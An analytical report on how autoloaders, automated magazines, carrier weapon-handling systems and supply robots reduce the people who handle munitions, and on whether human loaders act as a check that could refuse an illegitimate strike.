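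Nearly all the evidence comes from the unit, its parent formations or the manufacturer. In December the corps released a video of the vehicle firing, and Business Insider's *Ukrainian troops say a 'droid' with a .50-cal machine gun held off* (2025) cites the corps as its source for both the 45 days and the absence of casualties. A second officer confirmed the story to Kyiv Post, but he belongs to the same brigade.

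The mission may not have gone as smoothly as the unit says. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying that in some conditions ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. The Droid would have made about 44 one-way trips to and from its service crew. Even with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each trip, it would have had only about a one in ten chance of surviving them all. The route may have been unusually safe, or the vehicle lucky. A Droid probably did serve at the front for weeks with no infantry beside it, but the claim that it did so for 45 days without a break is unproven.

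In an interview with Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, Zinkevych said of such vehicles that "we still need people to manage them, maintain them, modernize them". His company trains operators for six weeks. The vehicle moved the people from the crossroads to a shelter several kilometres behind it.

This also limits what anyone could do by taking over the operator's controls. They would have only the rounds already in the gun, at most 300, and the charge left in the battery. If the service crew refused to service the vehicle, it would stop fighting within about two days, or within minutes if it fired heavily.

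## What do autoloaders and automated magazines replace?

The Droid's gun held 300 rounds, and people refilled it every two days. Tanks, howitzers and warships carry far heavier ammunition, and many now have machines to move it. An autoloader moves ammunition from a store inside a vehicle or turret into the gun. An automated magazine is an ammunition store in which remotely controlled machines select and move the munitions. People still have to bring the ammunition to both systems and put it in.

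### Tanks with and without a loader

The Russian T-72 keeps 22 rounds in a carousel, a ring of trays under the turret floor. Each round has two parts, a shell and a propellant charge. When the gunner picks a type of shell, the carousel turns until a tray holding that type is below a hoist. The gun tilts to a fixed angle, the hoist lifts the tray behind the gun, and a rammer pushes in the shell, then the charge. The breech closes and the gun swings back to its target.

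Stroud (2026), in *The Reason Why Some Modern Tanks Still Rely On Humans*, gives a rate of six to eight rounds a minute for some autoloaders of this family. At that rate, the carousel empties in about three or four minutes. The tank carries roughly 40 rounds, but the crew have to move those stored outside the carousel into it by hand, or load them straight into the gun, which is slow. After that, they need a truck to bring more rounds, which also have to be lifted into the tank.

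Other tanks keep their ready rounds at the back of the turret. The French Leclerc holds 22 there on a conveyor, which brings the chosen round to an opening behind the gun, where a rammer pushes it in. The crew is again three: a commander, a gunner and a driver.

The American M1 Abrams has a fourth crew member, the loader, who opens an armoured door at the back of the turret, pulls out a round, turns and pushes it into the gun. A well-trained loader can do this in about seven seconds, so the T-72's autoloader is no faster at first, but it keeps the same pace when a person would tire. The larger gain is that a turret without a loader can be smaller, which makes the whole tank smaller and harder to see.

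Armies that kept the loader had several reasons. A fourth crew member provides an extra pair of eyes, as Stroud mentions, and also shares the repairs and guard duty, which matters to a crew that may live in the vehicle for weeks. Safety was another reason. The T-72's crew sit on top of their ammunition, and in Ukraine hits have often set it off and blown the turret into the air. The Abrams keeps most of its rounds behind the armoured door, under roof panels designed to vent an explosion upwards.

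The U.S. Army plans to replace the human loader with an autoloader in its next tank, the M1E3, according to TWZ's *M1E3 next gen Abrams tank production could begin next year*. Nobody will sit in the turret, and the three remaining crew members will sit in the front of the hull. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s M-1E3 Abrams Tank Modernization Program* describes a manufacturer's 2022 demonstration vehicle that also had an unstaffed turret and would cut the crew from four to three. Putting the crew in the hull should address much of the old safety objection, because they no longer share a space with the ammunition in the turret. But they may be unable to reach the gun from their seats if the autoloader jams.

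The M1E3 Abrams is still at an early stage. The Army showed the first early prototype at the Detroit motor show in January 2026, according to John's *US Army unveils early Abrams prototype at North American International Auto Show* (2026). In August, hartpunkt's *Kampfpanzer M1E3 und Schützenpanzer XM30 gehen in die Truppenerprobung* (2026) reported that soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division would soon test it. By October the tank had been photographed firing live rounds, and four vehicles were due to reach the division in Texas by the end of the year, according to InternetUA's *Армія США показала танк майбутнього M1E3 Abrams у дії* (2026).

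### A howitzer that loads itself

Artillery crews have more to gain from automation than tank crews. A 155 mm shell weighs over 40 kg, and a battery may fire hundreds in a day. The crew of a hand-loaded gun also stand in the open, where enemy artillery can hit them.

The Swedish-designed Archer is a howitzer on a six-wheeled truck, and its crew load, aim and fire it from an armoured cab. *ARCHER Mobile Howitzer 6x6*, a brochure from the gun's maker, BAE Systems, says they never have to leave the cab during combat. A fire mission arrives as data, and the gun's computer works out the aim. The machinery then sets the shell's fuze electronically, takes the shell and the right number of propellant modules from two magazines, and loads them. The gun is ready about 20 seconds after the truck stops, and the truck can leave 20 seconds after the last shot.

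Archer's shell magazine holds 21 rounds, which the gun can fire in three minutes. A support vehicle carries up to 100 more in a modified shipping container and refills the gun in five minutes. The brochure does not give the number of people needed for refilling. It lists the gun's crew as three or four in one place and one to four in another, so one person can apparently operate it alone.

Britain has 14 Archers as a stopgap until it gets a newer howitzer, the RCH 155, according to Janes. The RCH 155 has a crew of two at the front and an automatic turret at the back (Army Recognition, *RCH 155 AGM*). Its maker, KNDS, presents the wall between the crew and the ammunition as protection for the crew (*RCH 155*). The turret holds 30 shells with their fuzes already fitted, according to the UK Defence Journal. Somebody therefore has to screw in the fuzes before the shells go into the magazine,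 whereas the crew of a hand-loaded gun would do this beside the gun.

In *Next-generation remote controlled artillery systems to transform British Army*, the British government announced that it was buying 72 of the systems and gave their rate of fire as eight rounds a minute. At that rate, a load of 30 shells lasts just under four minutes.

### The K10 and the automatic refill

South Korea has also automated part of the refill. Its K9 howitzer has a crew of five and takes ammunition from the K10, an armoured vehicle with no gun, built on the same chassis. Hanwha Aerospace (2024), which makes both, calls the K10 the world's first automatic resupply vehicle and says it holds 104 shells and 504 propellant charges. The K10 drives up to the back of the howitzer and extends a conveyor into it. Its crew choose the ammunition type at a control panel, and the machinery transfers the shells while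 everyone stays under armour.

The speed of the transfer is less certain. Miller, in *AUSA*, a report from an American arms fair, says the K10 transfers ten rounds a minute and can refill a K9 in five minutes, which fits the howitzer's 48 shells. But other published figures give 28 minutes to empty a K10, or fewer than four shells a minute, and Turkey's version reportedly takes 20 minutes to transfer 48. Five minutes looks like a best case with shells alone, and a refill will probably take two to four times as long. Miller also says the K10 has a crew of four, while others say three.

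The latest howitzer in the family, the K9A2, loads itself. It has a fully automated turret, and the crew falls from five to three, according to Overt Defense's *AUSA 2024* (2024). The crew can still work it by hand if the machinery fails. If a K9A2 and a K10 both started full, the gun could fire

48 + 104 = 152 shells

before anyone had to supply more from outside the two vehicles. Six or seven people would be enough to operate both. Filling the K10 again takes about 37 minutes, and that is where the stacks of shells and the people who lift them come back in.

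South Korea has an estimated 450 K10s, so this equipment is ordinary there, and it may spread further. InternetUA reports that in August 2026 the U.S. Army chose a wheeled version of the K9 for a programme to replace its towed M777 howitzers, and ordered six prototypes.

### Shots per human intervention

Suppose a gun has to fire 105 rounds, and count as one intervention each occasion on which people must handle ammunition before the gun can go on firing. With a hand-loaded howitzer, somebody loads every round, so there are 105 interventions, or one shot for each. Archer fires 21 rounds from a full magazine, so it needs

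105 ÷ 21 = 5 fills,

including the one before the first shot. That is 21 shots per intervention. The support vehicle's 100 shells cover the four later fills, with 16 to spare.

People still have to load the rounds into the magazine, and the five fills add up to 105 shells, so an autoloader may save much less labour than the ratio of 21 to one suggests. It shifts the work from before each shot, as in a hand-loaded gun, to before each batch, perhaps hours earlier and some distance from where the gun fires.

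Archer also cannot fire as fast as its magazine and refill times would allow. Firing five magazines at three minutes each, with four five-minute refills, would take 35 minutes for 105 rounds. BAE Systems gives the continuous rate as 54 rounds in 35 minutes, about half as many, so refilling probably does not limit the rate of fire in a long bombardment. The brochure does not explain the difference, but barrel heat limits most guns.

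An autoloader matters much more if people stop work. A hand-loaded gun can fire at most the one round already in it after its crew refuse, while Archer can still fire 21 after its resupply crew refuse, and that crew have about three minutes to change anyone's mind. In the formula L + rt, an autoloader raises L, because every shell in a full automatic magazine is already a loaded weapon. Britain's 72 RCH 155s would hold 72 × 30 = 2,160 such shells if the army kept them all full.

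| Weapon | Crew | Rounds the machine can load before a refill | Time to fire them at the top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Abrams tank | 4 | None, a person loads each one | – |
| T-72 tank | 3 | 22 | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Archer howitzer | 3 or 4 | 21 | 3 minutes |
| RCH 155 howitzer | 2 | 30 | About 4 minutes |
| K9A2 howitzer | 3 | 48 | 6 minutes, at the older K9's rate |

All of these vehicles still have a crew, who drive to the firing position and operate the gun. The autoloader has removed only the person who lifted the shells. The remaining crew could refuse a fire mission, but they would do so as the people who fire the gun rather than load it, and they would need some reason to doubt the coordinates on the screen. Removing the loader also makes it much easier to build a gun that fires with nobody aboard, because no task inside the turret then has to be done by hand.

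### The Queen Elizabeth-class carriers

Ships have room for bigger machines. Britain's two aircraft carriers, HMS Queen Elizabeth and HMS Prince of Wales, have the Highly Mechanised Weapon Handling System, which stores bombs and missiles on pallets and moves them around below decks. Faircount Media Group's commemorative book *HMS Queen Elizabeth* compares it to airport baggage handling. A UK Defence Journal reporter who toured the ship thought the system was easily the size of a medium supermarket.

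People first load the munitions into the magazines. Hibbert explains in *Handle with care* that each pallet has an electronic tag with details of how to store, lift and deliver its load. According to Army Technology, a control system tracks every pallet's location. Once loaded, the magazines need no staff, and operators at a central position call up the munitions they want.

Machines called moles carry the pallets of weapons. IMechE's *Weapons handling system for the new aircraft carrier begins to take shape*, written while the system was still under construction, gives the best account of them. The 56 moles come in two shapes, one that runs forward and aft along fixed tracks and one that runs from side to side. Each has electric motors for travelling and lifting. No single mole can reach the whole magazine, so they pass pallets to each other where their tracks meet. Together they can put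 a pallet anywhere in the magazine or take it to a lift.

The lift carries the pallet up to a weapon preparation area or to the hangar, where people take over. The Royal Navy's *F-35 fully loaded for first time on HMS Queen Elizabeth* (2019) describes technicians getting the weapons ready in the preparation area before a second set of lifts takes them to the flight deck. Air engineering technicians then wheel them to the aircraft on trolleys and fit them under the wings and in the bomb bay. The load on that occasion was inert bombs and air-to-air missiles.

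The saving in labour is large if the published figure is right. *The Queen Elizabeth Class*, a 2014 paper by a researcher at RUSI, a London defence institute, says the system cut the number of people needed from 150 to around fifty, but does not say which jobs the fifty do. The ship first sailed three years later, so the figure must come from the design and not from experience at sea. Babcock, which designed the system, claimed in the same period that it delivers munitions faster than people could by hand.

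RUSI also gives the ship's target at full stretch, about 70 sorties a day. If all the handlers worked 12 hours, 150 people would put in

150 × 12 ÷ 70 = 26 person-hours per sortie,

and fifty would put in about nine. So the labour limit can stay where it was with a third of the people. Whether the refusal check gets weaker is harder to say. There are 100 fewer people who might notice something odd, but each of the remaining fifty is harder to replace, and the few at the central controls can stop every pallet on the ship.

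An intruder who took over those controls could perhaps bring pallets out of the magazine without anyone going in to fetch them. The Royal Navy says the system has safety features to prevent "any wrong moves", which presumably means a mole hitting something or leaving a pallet in the wrong place. Those features might not prevent a mole from delivering the wrong bombs. The pallets would still stop at the preparation area until a technician dealt with them.

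This is why the arithmetic for howitzers does not apply to the carriers. Archer's magazine feeds the gun directly, but the moles' tracks end several steps short of the aircraft, and people still have to prepare and load every weapon. HMS Queen Elizabeth therefore gets no more shots per human intervention than an air base without moles.

The magazines also have to be filled, normally by a supply ship at sea, but Britain does not always have one available. In autumn 2026 HMS Prince of Wales took on ammunition at a military jetty in Norway, the first time either British carrier had done so in a port outside the United Kingdom. Royal Navy's *UK flagship arrives in Oslo for UK-led international talks on security* (2026) describes Norwegian boats patrolling the fjord and armed positions on the jetty during the loading. Later in the deployment the ship's crew practised loading live Paveway IV guided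 bombs, which the jets then dropped.

Machinery on this scale needs maintenance. *Highly Mechanised Weapons Handling System* (2025), a May notice from Defence Equipment and Support, the British defence ministry's purchasing arm, estimated that spares and support would cost £10 million before tax for five years from June 2026. RUSI worried that the small crew, about 650 without the air group, would struggle to deal with fire or flooding. The crew would presumably also struggle if the moles stopped and it had to move the bombs another way.

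Mechanised weapon storage is spreading to smaller ships. Britain's Type 26 frigates will have a mechanised store for their helicopters' weapons, with an option for no manual handling even in heavy seas, according to Hibbert. The UK Defence Journal reports that the first store, for HMS Glasgow, has passed its factory tests.

### The Ford-class weapons elevators

The newest American carriers automate less of the route and have had much more trouble with it. USS Gerald R. Ford has 11 weapons elevators. They run on magnetic motors instead of cables, according to Fabey's *USN reports further progress on Ford Advanced Weapons Elevators*. Some lift munitions from the magazines to a handling area, and others carry them from there to the flight deck. Sailors still build the bombs and push them on carts from one elevator to the next.

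The shipyard delivered the carrier Ford in 2017 with its weapons elevators unfinished. The Navy promised a senator that it would fix technical problems with all 11 by September 2019, and he asked for monthly updates, according to Shephard Media's *US lawmaker monitoring elevator woes on new aircraft carrier*. The Navy certified the sixth in July 2020, according to Fabey's *US Navy certifies carrier Ford's sixth advanced weapons elevator*, but did not certify the last until 2021, according to The Maritime Executive's *Further 20-Month Delivery Delay for Carrier John F. Kennedy*.

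Much of this was avoidable. The Maritime Executive's *Future Ford-Class Carrier Orders May Be at Risk* (2026) says the builders installed the elevators, the ship's new catapults and its arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land, before anyone had fully tested them. The second ship, John F. Kennedy, has the same problem. Budget documents cited in Defense News' *New aircraft carriers face years of delivery delays* (2025) attribute a further delay partly to continuing work on its elevators.

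Certified elevators may still be too slow. *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons tester, reports that Ford has yet to build bombs and move them to the flight deck at the rates its designers assumed. This does not prove that the ship can't reach those rates. The Navy called off a four-day trial planned for mid-2025 because the launch and recovery equipment needed maintenance, and Ford's crew say the ship flew enough sorties on deployment to meet its orders.

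According to the same assessment, the crew still rely on off-ship technical support to correct hardware and software failures in the elevators. The ship now needs fewer handlers, but it depends on a few specialists who can repair the elevators' magnetic motors. These specialists are scarcer than handlers, and some of them are not aboard.

### The gun with 335 rounds

The American Zumwalt-class destroyers came closest to removing people from ammunition handling altogether. Each had two 155 mm guns with automated magazines below them. RUSI thought the British carriers' system "not quite as impressive" because the Zumwalt's machinery supplied ammunition to the gun "without any human involvement".

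Each Advanced Gun System had 335 rounds in its automated magazine, according to Naval News' *US Navy Discloses 155mm Advanced Gun System’s Preliminary Fate*, and a separate storeroom held another 320 that the crew would have had to move by hand. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, the makers cut the rate of fire to ten rounds a minute in 2005 to save weight. At that rate, each gun could in theory have fired for more than half an hour, using all 335 rounds, before it needed a handler. Its magazine held 16 times as many rounds as Archer's.

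It never did so in combat, because there was nothing to fire. The magazine and loading machinery could not take standard army shells, only a guided shell made specially for these guns. The Navy cut the class from 32 ships to three, which left too few guns to spread the cost over, and the price of a shell rose above $800,000. At that price, filling both automated magazines on one ship would have cost

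670 × $800,000 = $536 million.

Janes reports that the Navy stopped buying the shells in November 2016. Even with human loaders, the gun could not have fired ordinary shells, because its interior was the wrong shape for them. The automated magazine made a cheap replacement harder to find, because any new shell would also have had to fit the machinery.

Workers lifted the first gun off USS Zumwalt on 7 May 2024, according to Naval News' *US Navy removes first 155mm AGS from USS Zumwalt at Ingalls Shipbuilding*. The Navy at first meant to leave the other in place, but The Maritime Executive's *Ingalls Removes USS Zumwalt's Iconic Guns, Installs Hypersonic Missiles* says photographs seem to show both gone. The ship now has launch tubes for 12 hypersonic missiles in their place. Like the ship's vertical launch cells, these tubes hold missiles loaded in advance, and no machine aboard can reload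 either after firing.

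## Can robots load weapons and resupply launchers?

An autoloader handles a few types of round, which are stored in known places and follow the same short path every time. A robot working outside such a mechanism has to find the munition, carry it over open ground and fit it to a launcher whose exact position varies.

Many robotic loading projects are powered aids that make a loader's work lighter or quicker. Some let the loader work by remote control from a distance. A handful aim to do the job with nobody present, and only these could remove both the limit that labour places on strikes and the check that comes from loaders being able to refuse.

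### What makes the job hard

Weapons and mounts vary widely. An F-35 can carry bombs in internal bays, an F-16 carries them under its wings, and each aircraft takes several kinds of munition. The U.S. Air Force certifies its loaders by type of munition, and a robot would have to master the same combinations of munition and mount. A 2,000-pound bomb must line up precisely with its mount, even though the aircraft may settle on its wheels during loading. Someone then has to connect cables and handle safety pins, which are small and often hard to reach.

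A robotic arm that lifts artillery shells must also withstand field conditions, including heat, cold, sand, dust, humidity and the shock and vibration of driving, according to Popular Science's *How a robotic arm could help the US Army lift artillery shells*.

A warehouse might tolerate a robot that drops one parcel in 10,000. If a robot with that record lifted each of the 1,200 munitions in the Minot exercise once, it would drop one in roughly every eight such exercises. Most bombs should not explode when dropped, but work would stop while somebody inspected the bomb.

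The danger of an explosion can also keep crews from using machines they already have. The U.S. Army's M992 ammunition carrier has a conveyor that passes shells straight into a howitzer. In 2020, Breaking Defense reported that the conveyor did not always work well in the field. A carrier full of shells and propellant would also explode violently if hit, so crews commonly parked it under cover, well away from the guns, and carried the shells across by hand.

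Connecting a fuel hose is a simpler version of the same alignment problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Research Lab conducts second successful robot refueler test* (2010) describes trials at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida with a mock-up of an F-35's fuel panel. A metal truss connected the robot's vehicle to a pivot in the ground, so it could drive only along an arc. A camera and a laser range finder measured the panel's angle. The robot opened the panel door with one tool, held it open with a separate arm, changed to a fuel nozzle and attached it. After a pause to simulate fueling, it reversed these steps.

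The engineers had given the robot a refuelling task much easier than loading a bomb, which involved one standard fitting, a fixed path and no explosives. The plan still called for an operator to watch and confirm the robot's actions, perhaps from several hundred feet away. Field tests were due to follow, but ground crews were still doing the refuelling in the F-35 hot turns of 2025.

### Aircraft loaders

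The most recent American project is a modest change to how crews load the B-52. They lift munitions with a hydraulic loader, the ADU-468, and turn part of it with a hand wrench. In July 2026 Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American bomber force, tested a kit that replaces the wrench with a remote-controlled motor. The kit should cost less than $1,000 and save about 25 minutes per load, according to Green's *AFGSC tests munition loader defense tech to upgrade B-52 operations*. It grew out of an undergraduate's project to reverse-engineer the loader and make digital models of it. The command has not yet decided whether to field the kit.

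Despite the remote control, this is a powered aid. For a B-52's crew of four, the saving comes to

4 × 25 = 100 minutes

of working time per load, and the crew stays the same size.

A more ambitious machine had been brought to the same base, Barksdale in Louisiana, in 2021. Pugh, in *Forging the Air Force of tommorow*, describes the MHU-TSX, a prototype robotic loader by Square One Systems Design. A Global Strike Command official said the design of the existing equipment was 50 to 60 years old and did not suit newer, heavier hypersonic weapons. The company's head of engineering said that an added sensor package would let the loader work largely by itself under human supervision. That package was a possible future addition, and airmen at Barksdale were still expecting revisions to the basic version.

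Two other prototypes are at a similar stage. SBCC's *RISE™ Robotics Arm Reaches a Successful Demonstration* reports that RISE Robotics has demonstrated the SuperJammer, a boom arm for loading munitions, at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. In 2025 RISE Robotics announced an Air Force award to test its vehicle in operational settings. Stratom is developing SALT, an electric lift truck for loading fighters, to replace a model from the 1950s. Defence Blog reports that airmen would steer it with a wired remote and that loading would take far fewer people. Stratom plans to add alignment assistance and driverless loading in later versions.

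None of these companies seems to have shown a machine hanging a weapon on an aircraft by itself. Five years after the robot came to Barksdale, the command returned there to test a motor for a wrench. Cheap improvements to old equipment may be a better purchase than robots for now.

Stratom has gone further with cargo. Its Autonomous Pallet Loader has loaded and unloaded a standard military pallet weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stratom wins SBIR Phase III contract for autonomous cargo handling*. Pallets all have the same base, so the loader avoids much of the variety that makes bombs difficult to handle. Stratom is still adapting the loader to munitions, and a project summary published by Navy SBIR, a research programme for small businesses, gives the third quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the next level of technical readiness. Even then,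 the loader would only take bombs off a transport aircraft, and people would still have to assemble them and load them onto a fighter.

### Shells and missile pods

Howitzer shells are also fairly uniform, and soldiers have good reason to want help with them. An American officer told the Army's news service in 2020 that soldiers lifted each 100-pound shell at least five times before firing it. For the 95 rounds in a full M992, that is

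95 × 5 × 100 = 47,500 pounds

of lifting, or more than 21 tonnes.

The Army asked industry for ideas that year and received 83 proposals. According to Breaking Defense, it paid six companies $150,000 each to spend 12 weeks refining theirs. It wanted robots to unpack pallets, and small vehicles or drones to carry a few shells at a time to a gun at least a kilometre away. It also wanted exoskeletons, which are powered or sprung frames that help the wearer lift.

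One of the six, Apptronik, later developed a pair of robotic arms to fill the ammunition carrier and then pass shells to a new long-range howitzer. *Army Eyes Autonomous Robotic Arm to Rapidly Resupply its Futuristic Long-Range Howitzer* (2021) quotes the company's Cardenas describing the existing work as "entirely manual" and slow. The Army dropped that howitzer in 2024.

Self-driving vehicles have come closer to regular use. American paratroopers used one called ULTRA to resupply mortar units during a 2025 exercise, according to Army Times' *Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply*. In August 2026 the U.S. Army chose six companies, including ULTRA's maker, Overland AI, to provide robots to carry supplies to front-line troops. These vehicles do the driver's job, but a mortar crew still drops each bomb into the tube by hand.

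Missile pods look like the easiest munitions for a robot to load because they arrive sealed, they have a standard outer shape, and launchers such as HIMARS already hoist them with a winch. The U.S. Army wants to automate the rest of the job with its Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (CAML), a truck that could drive and fire with or without a crew. The larger version would fire Tomahawks or Patriot interceptors, and the smaller one would use the same pods as HIMARS. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army to brief industry on autonomous crewed or uncrewed missile launchers* (2025) says the smaller launcher would have its own resupply vehicle that could reload pods with "minimal to no human intervention".

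So far automatic reload is only a requirement. In August 2026 the Army gave the Georgia Tech Research Institute a contract worth up to $33.4 million to fit the parts together over about 36 months. The U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026) states that the work is a prototype demonstration, not a production decision. Soldiers fired an earlier version of the launcher in June 2025, but the announcement mentions no automatic reload.

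If it works, it will have much the same effect as a bigger magazine. Suppose a launcher holds one pod of six rockets and its resupply vehicle carries four more, which is only a guess. The pair could then fire

6 + (4 × 6) = 30 rockets

before anyone had to handle a pod. A crew who refused to refill the resupply vehicle would have no effect on those 30.

### Ukraine's supply robots

Ukraine already uses robots to carry ammunition on a large scale. Its Defence Ministry publishes monthly counts of missions by uncrewed ground vehicles, nearly all of them to deliver supplies or bring back the wounded.

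| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| September and October together | About 59,900 |
| November | 31,769 |

The figures up to August come from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The same outlet's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, which reports the ministry's release of 8 December, gives the November count and a total of 203,019 for the eleven months. The figure for September and October is that total minus the other months.

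Growth slowed in the autumn. August's count was 26 per cent above July's, but November's was about 6 per cent above the September–October average. Bad weather may be one reason. Zinkevych, whose unit operated the Droid TW 12.7, said in an earlier year that robots had carried up to 80 per cent of supplies in summer and about 50 per cent once the weather worsened and vehicles ran short, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones*.

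Most of the growth in missions in the first half of the year came from units that had just started using ground robots. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Missions per unit work out at 64 in January and 61 in May, or about two a day in both months.

The mission counts are probably accurate, since units log each mission in a battlefield management system and specialists at Brave1, a government technology agency, verify them. But verified missions earn units points that they can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to log trips that might once have gone unrecorded. The real growth may therefore be somewhat smaller than the counts suggest.

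The number of missions does not show what share of supplies robots carry. Small Wars Journal put that share at roughly 80 per cent of all front-line logistics in May 2026 and said the ministry wanted 100 per cent. That seems high for the whole front, because similar figures come from units known for using robots heavily. Bidochko reports that robots make up to 90 per cent of deliveries in one specialist drone regiment, and the Lowy Institute cites a colonel's figure of 70 per cent for the 3rd Assault Brigade. The brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in a month in early 2026, ten times the amount a year earlier. None of these sources separates ammunition from food and water.

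People load and unload the robots. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows one delivery by Khartiia, a Ukrainian National Guard formation. Soldiers stacked ammunition, water and cigarettes on a vehicle called Tarhan and took it by trailer to a launch site, where they uncovered it and lowered the ramp. An operator dozens of kilometres away then drove it to the front at about 8 km/h, and soldiers there unloaded it. The sergeant in charge had made such trips himself before robots were used.

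Tarhan carried nearly 200 kg, about the weight of four howitzer shells. Robots of this size suit infantry positions much better than artillery batteries. Larger ones exist, and a manufacturer told UNITED24 Media that a robot could move a 500 kg load that might otherwise take ten soldiers.

The robots also create work behind the front. Khartiia's technicians add radios to each new vehicle, program it and test it before its first mission. One brigade reported losing two to five robots a day in late 2025, according to the head of a company that supplied it. At that rate the brigade would have to prepare 60 to 150 replacements a month.

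Supply robots may soon need fewer people to drive them. In October 2026 Khartiia's Lava Regiment, which specialises in uncrewed systems, sent out a supply robot that drove itself for 93 per cent of a 20 km route, and an operator drove the remaining 1.4 km. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), a separate system first scanned the route with lasers to build a three-dimensional model. The robot then used cameras to detect the road and obstacles, and software to steer. The regiment wants one operator to supervise several vehicles, and a robot that needs less guidance is also less exposed to Russian jamming.

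At least one manufacturer is working on a robot that can unload itself. TechUkraine's *The Heavyweights of the Last Mile* (2026) describes a prototype called Mamont, which carries 700 kg and can tip its load out like a dump truck. Tipping would work for sacks of food and perhaps for boxed cartridges, but hardly for drones or anything with a fuze fitted, and somebody at the position would still have to pick the load up.

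### Docking stations for drones

Companies already sell docking stations that service small camera drones with nobody present. The drone lands on a pad, a lid closes over it, and the station charges or swaps the battery. Police forces and industrial sites use these drones for patrols.

A reconnaissance drone only needs recharging. A drone that drops bombs also needs someone or something to load a new munition into its release mechanism and remove the safeguards. Until a station can do both, the rate of strikes depends on a person, however quickly the battery charges. Most of Ukraine's small attack drones never come back, so a station for them is a launcher with a stock of drones inside, useful only until the last one leaves.

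The Lowy Institute describes a Ukrainian ground robot that carries a stock of explosive drones to a hidden launch point and releases them there. This moves the launch closer to the enemy and keeps the operators further away, but people presumably still prepare and load the drones before the robot sets off.

### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot could in principle use the trolleys, lift trucks and tools that handlers use now. An air force would not have to redesign its aircraft or magazines, so if humanoids became good enough, automation could spread much faster than it has with specially built loaders.

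The Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot made by the American company Foundation Future Industries, is far from able to load heavy munitions. Two went to Ukraine in February 2026, mainly for supply tasks in dangerous areas. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* reports that each costs about $150,000, carries only about 20 kg, is not waterproof and has too little battery life for large-scale use. The company says its next model will carry twice as much, but 40 kg is still slightly less than the weight of a 155 mm shell and less than a fifth of the weight of a 500-pound bomb.

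Foundation also has US government research contracts worth $24 million for inspection, logistics and weapons-related work. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the US military trial was limited to handling weapons and did not include firing them, according to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. "Handling weapons" could mean picking up a rifle rather than loading munitions. No public account seems to describe a humanoid loading a munition, live or inert, onto a launcher or an aircraft.

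Simpler robots do handle live munitions by remote control. *Yuma Test Center demonstrates capabilities of new robots used for ammunition recovery* (Henderson, 2024) describes three tracked robots that the U.S. Army's Yuma test centre in Arizona bought for the technicians who recover ammunition from its ranges. In that work, keeping people away from the explosive matters more than speed or exact placement, so it suits today's robots much better than loading a fighter does.

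### From store to launch with nobody present

No armed force is publicly known to handle munitions without people all the way from storage to launch. Ukraine, which uses supply robots more than anyone, does not appear to be close. Bidochko cites the Kyiv School of Economics Institute, which lists loading, unloading and choosing routes among the tasks that Ukraine should automate next. The head of Ark Robotics, a maker of ground robots, estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

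Machines can already do many of the individual jobs. British carriers have moles that bring pallets out of a magazine, Khartiia has a truck-like robot that drives most of a supply route, and South Korea's K10 passes shells into a howitzer. But these machines belong to different forces and handle different loads. People still handle the transfers between machines and fit many of the fuzes. Connecting the machines would require common packaging and a shared control system as well as better robots, which is another reason to expect handling to be fully automated for sealed missile pods before it is for bombs.

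A force can avoid the problem for a single attack by doing all the handling beforehand. In July 2026 an uncrewed Ukrainian boat carried a ground robot armed with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and opened fire. No soldier landed with it, and it had only the ammunition it brought.

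## Would handlers notice or refuse an illegitimate strike?

Where people still load weapons, they could in principle stop a strike by refusing to load them. They would first have to notice that something was wrong, and their job gives them little information that would reveal it.

### What a load crew knows

A load crew's instructions cover the aircraft's number, the type and quantity of munitions, where each one goes and when the aircraft must be ready. A typical task might be to hang two 2,000-pound guided bombs on a particular F-16 by 2 a.m. The crew do not normally learn the target, the reason for attacking it or who originated the order. The task comes from a supervisor they know, so an order forged at headquarters would reach them through a person they trust.

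Secrecy is one reason for telling them so little, and often nobody has chosen the target yet.

Crews can still notice when a job is unusual. They know whether a bomb is live or inert, whether the squadron had planned to fly that night and what it usually carries. A crew told to load live bombs at midnight in peacetime, with no exercise on the calendar, would probably ask why. But a false answer, such as a claim that terrorists had attacked the capital, might satisfy them.

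Under military law, troops are expected to refuse criminal orders, but those who merely doubt an order's legality get little help. Under the American manual for courts-martial, troops may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Someone who carries out an unlawful order can plead obedience as a defence, unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court also rules out this defence for war crimes if the order was manifestly unlawful.

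An order to load two bombs on an F-16 looks the same whether the pilot is going to attack an enemy barracks or a parliament. A crew who obey it in ignorance are probably safe from prosecution. If they refuse on a hunch and turn out to be wrong, they can face a court-martial. So handlers can seldom act on their duty to refuse, because that duty depends on the target and the reason for the strike, which they don't know.

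### The Minot–Barksdale incident

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52, six on a pylon under each wing. The U.S. Air Force was moving missiles of this type to Barksdale in Louisiana. All 12 should have had their nuclear warheads removed, but six still had them. The bomber flew more than 1,400 miles the next morning, and its pilots did not know they were carrying nuclear warheads.

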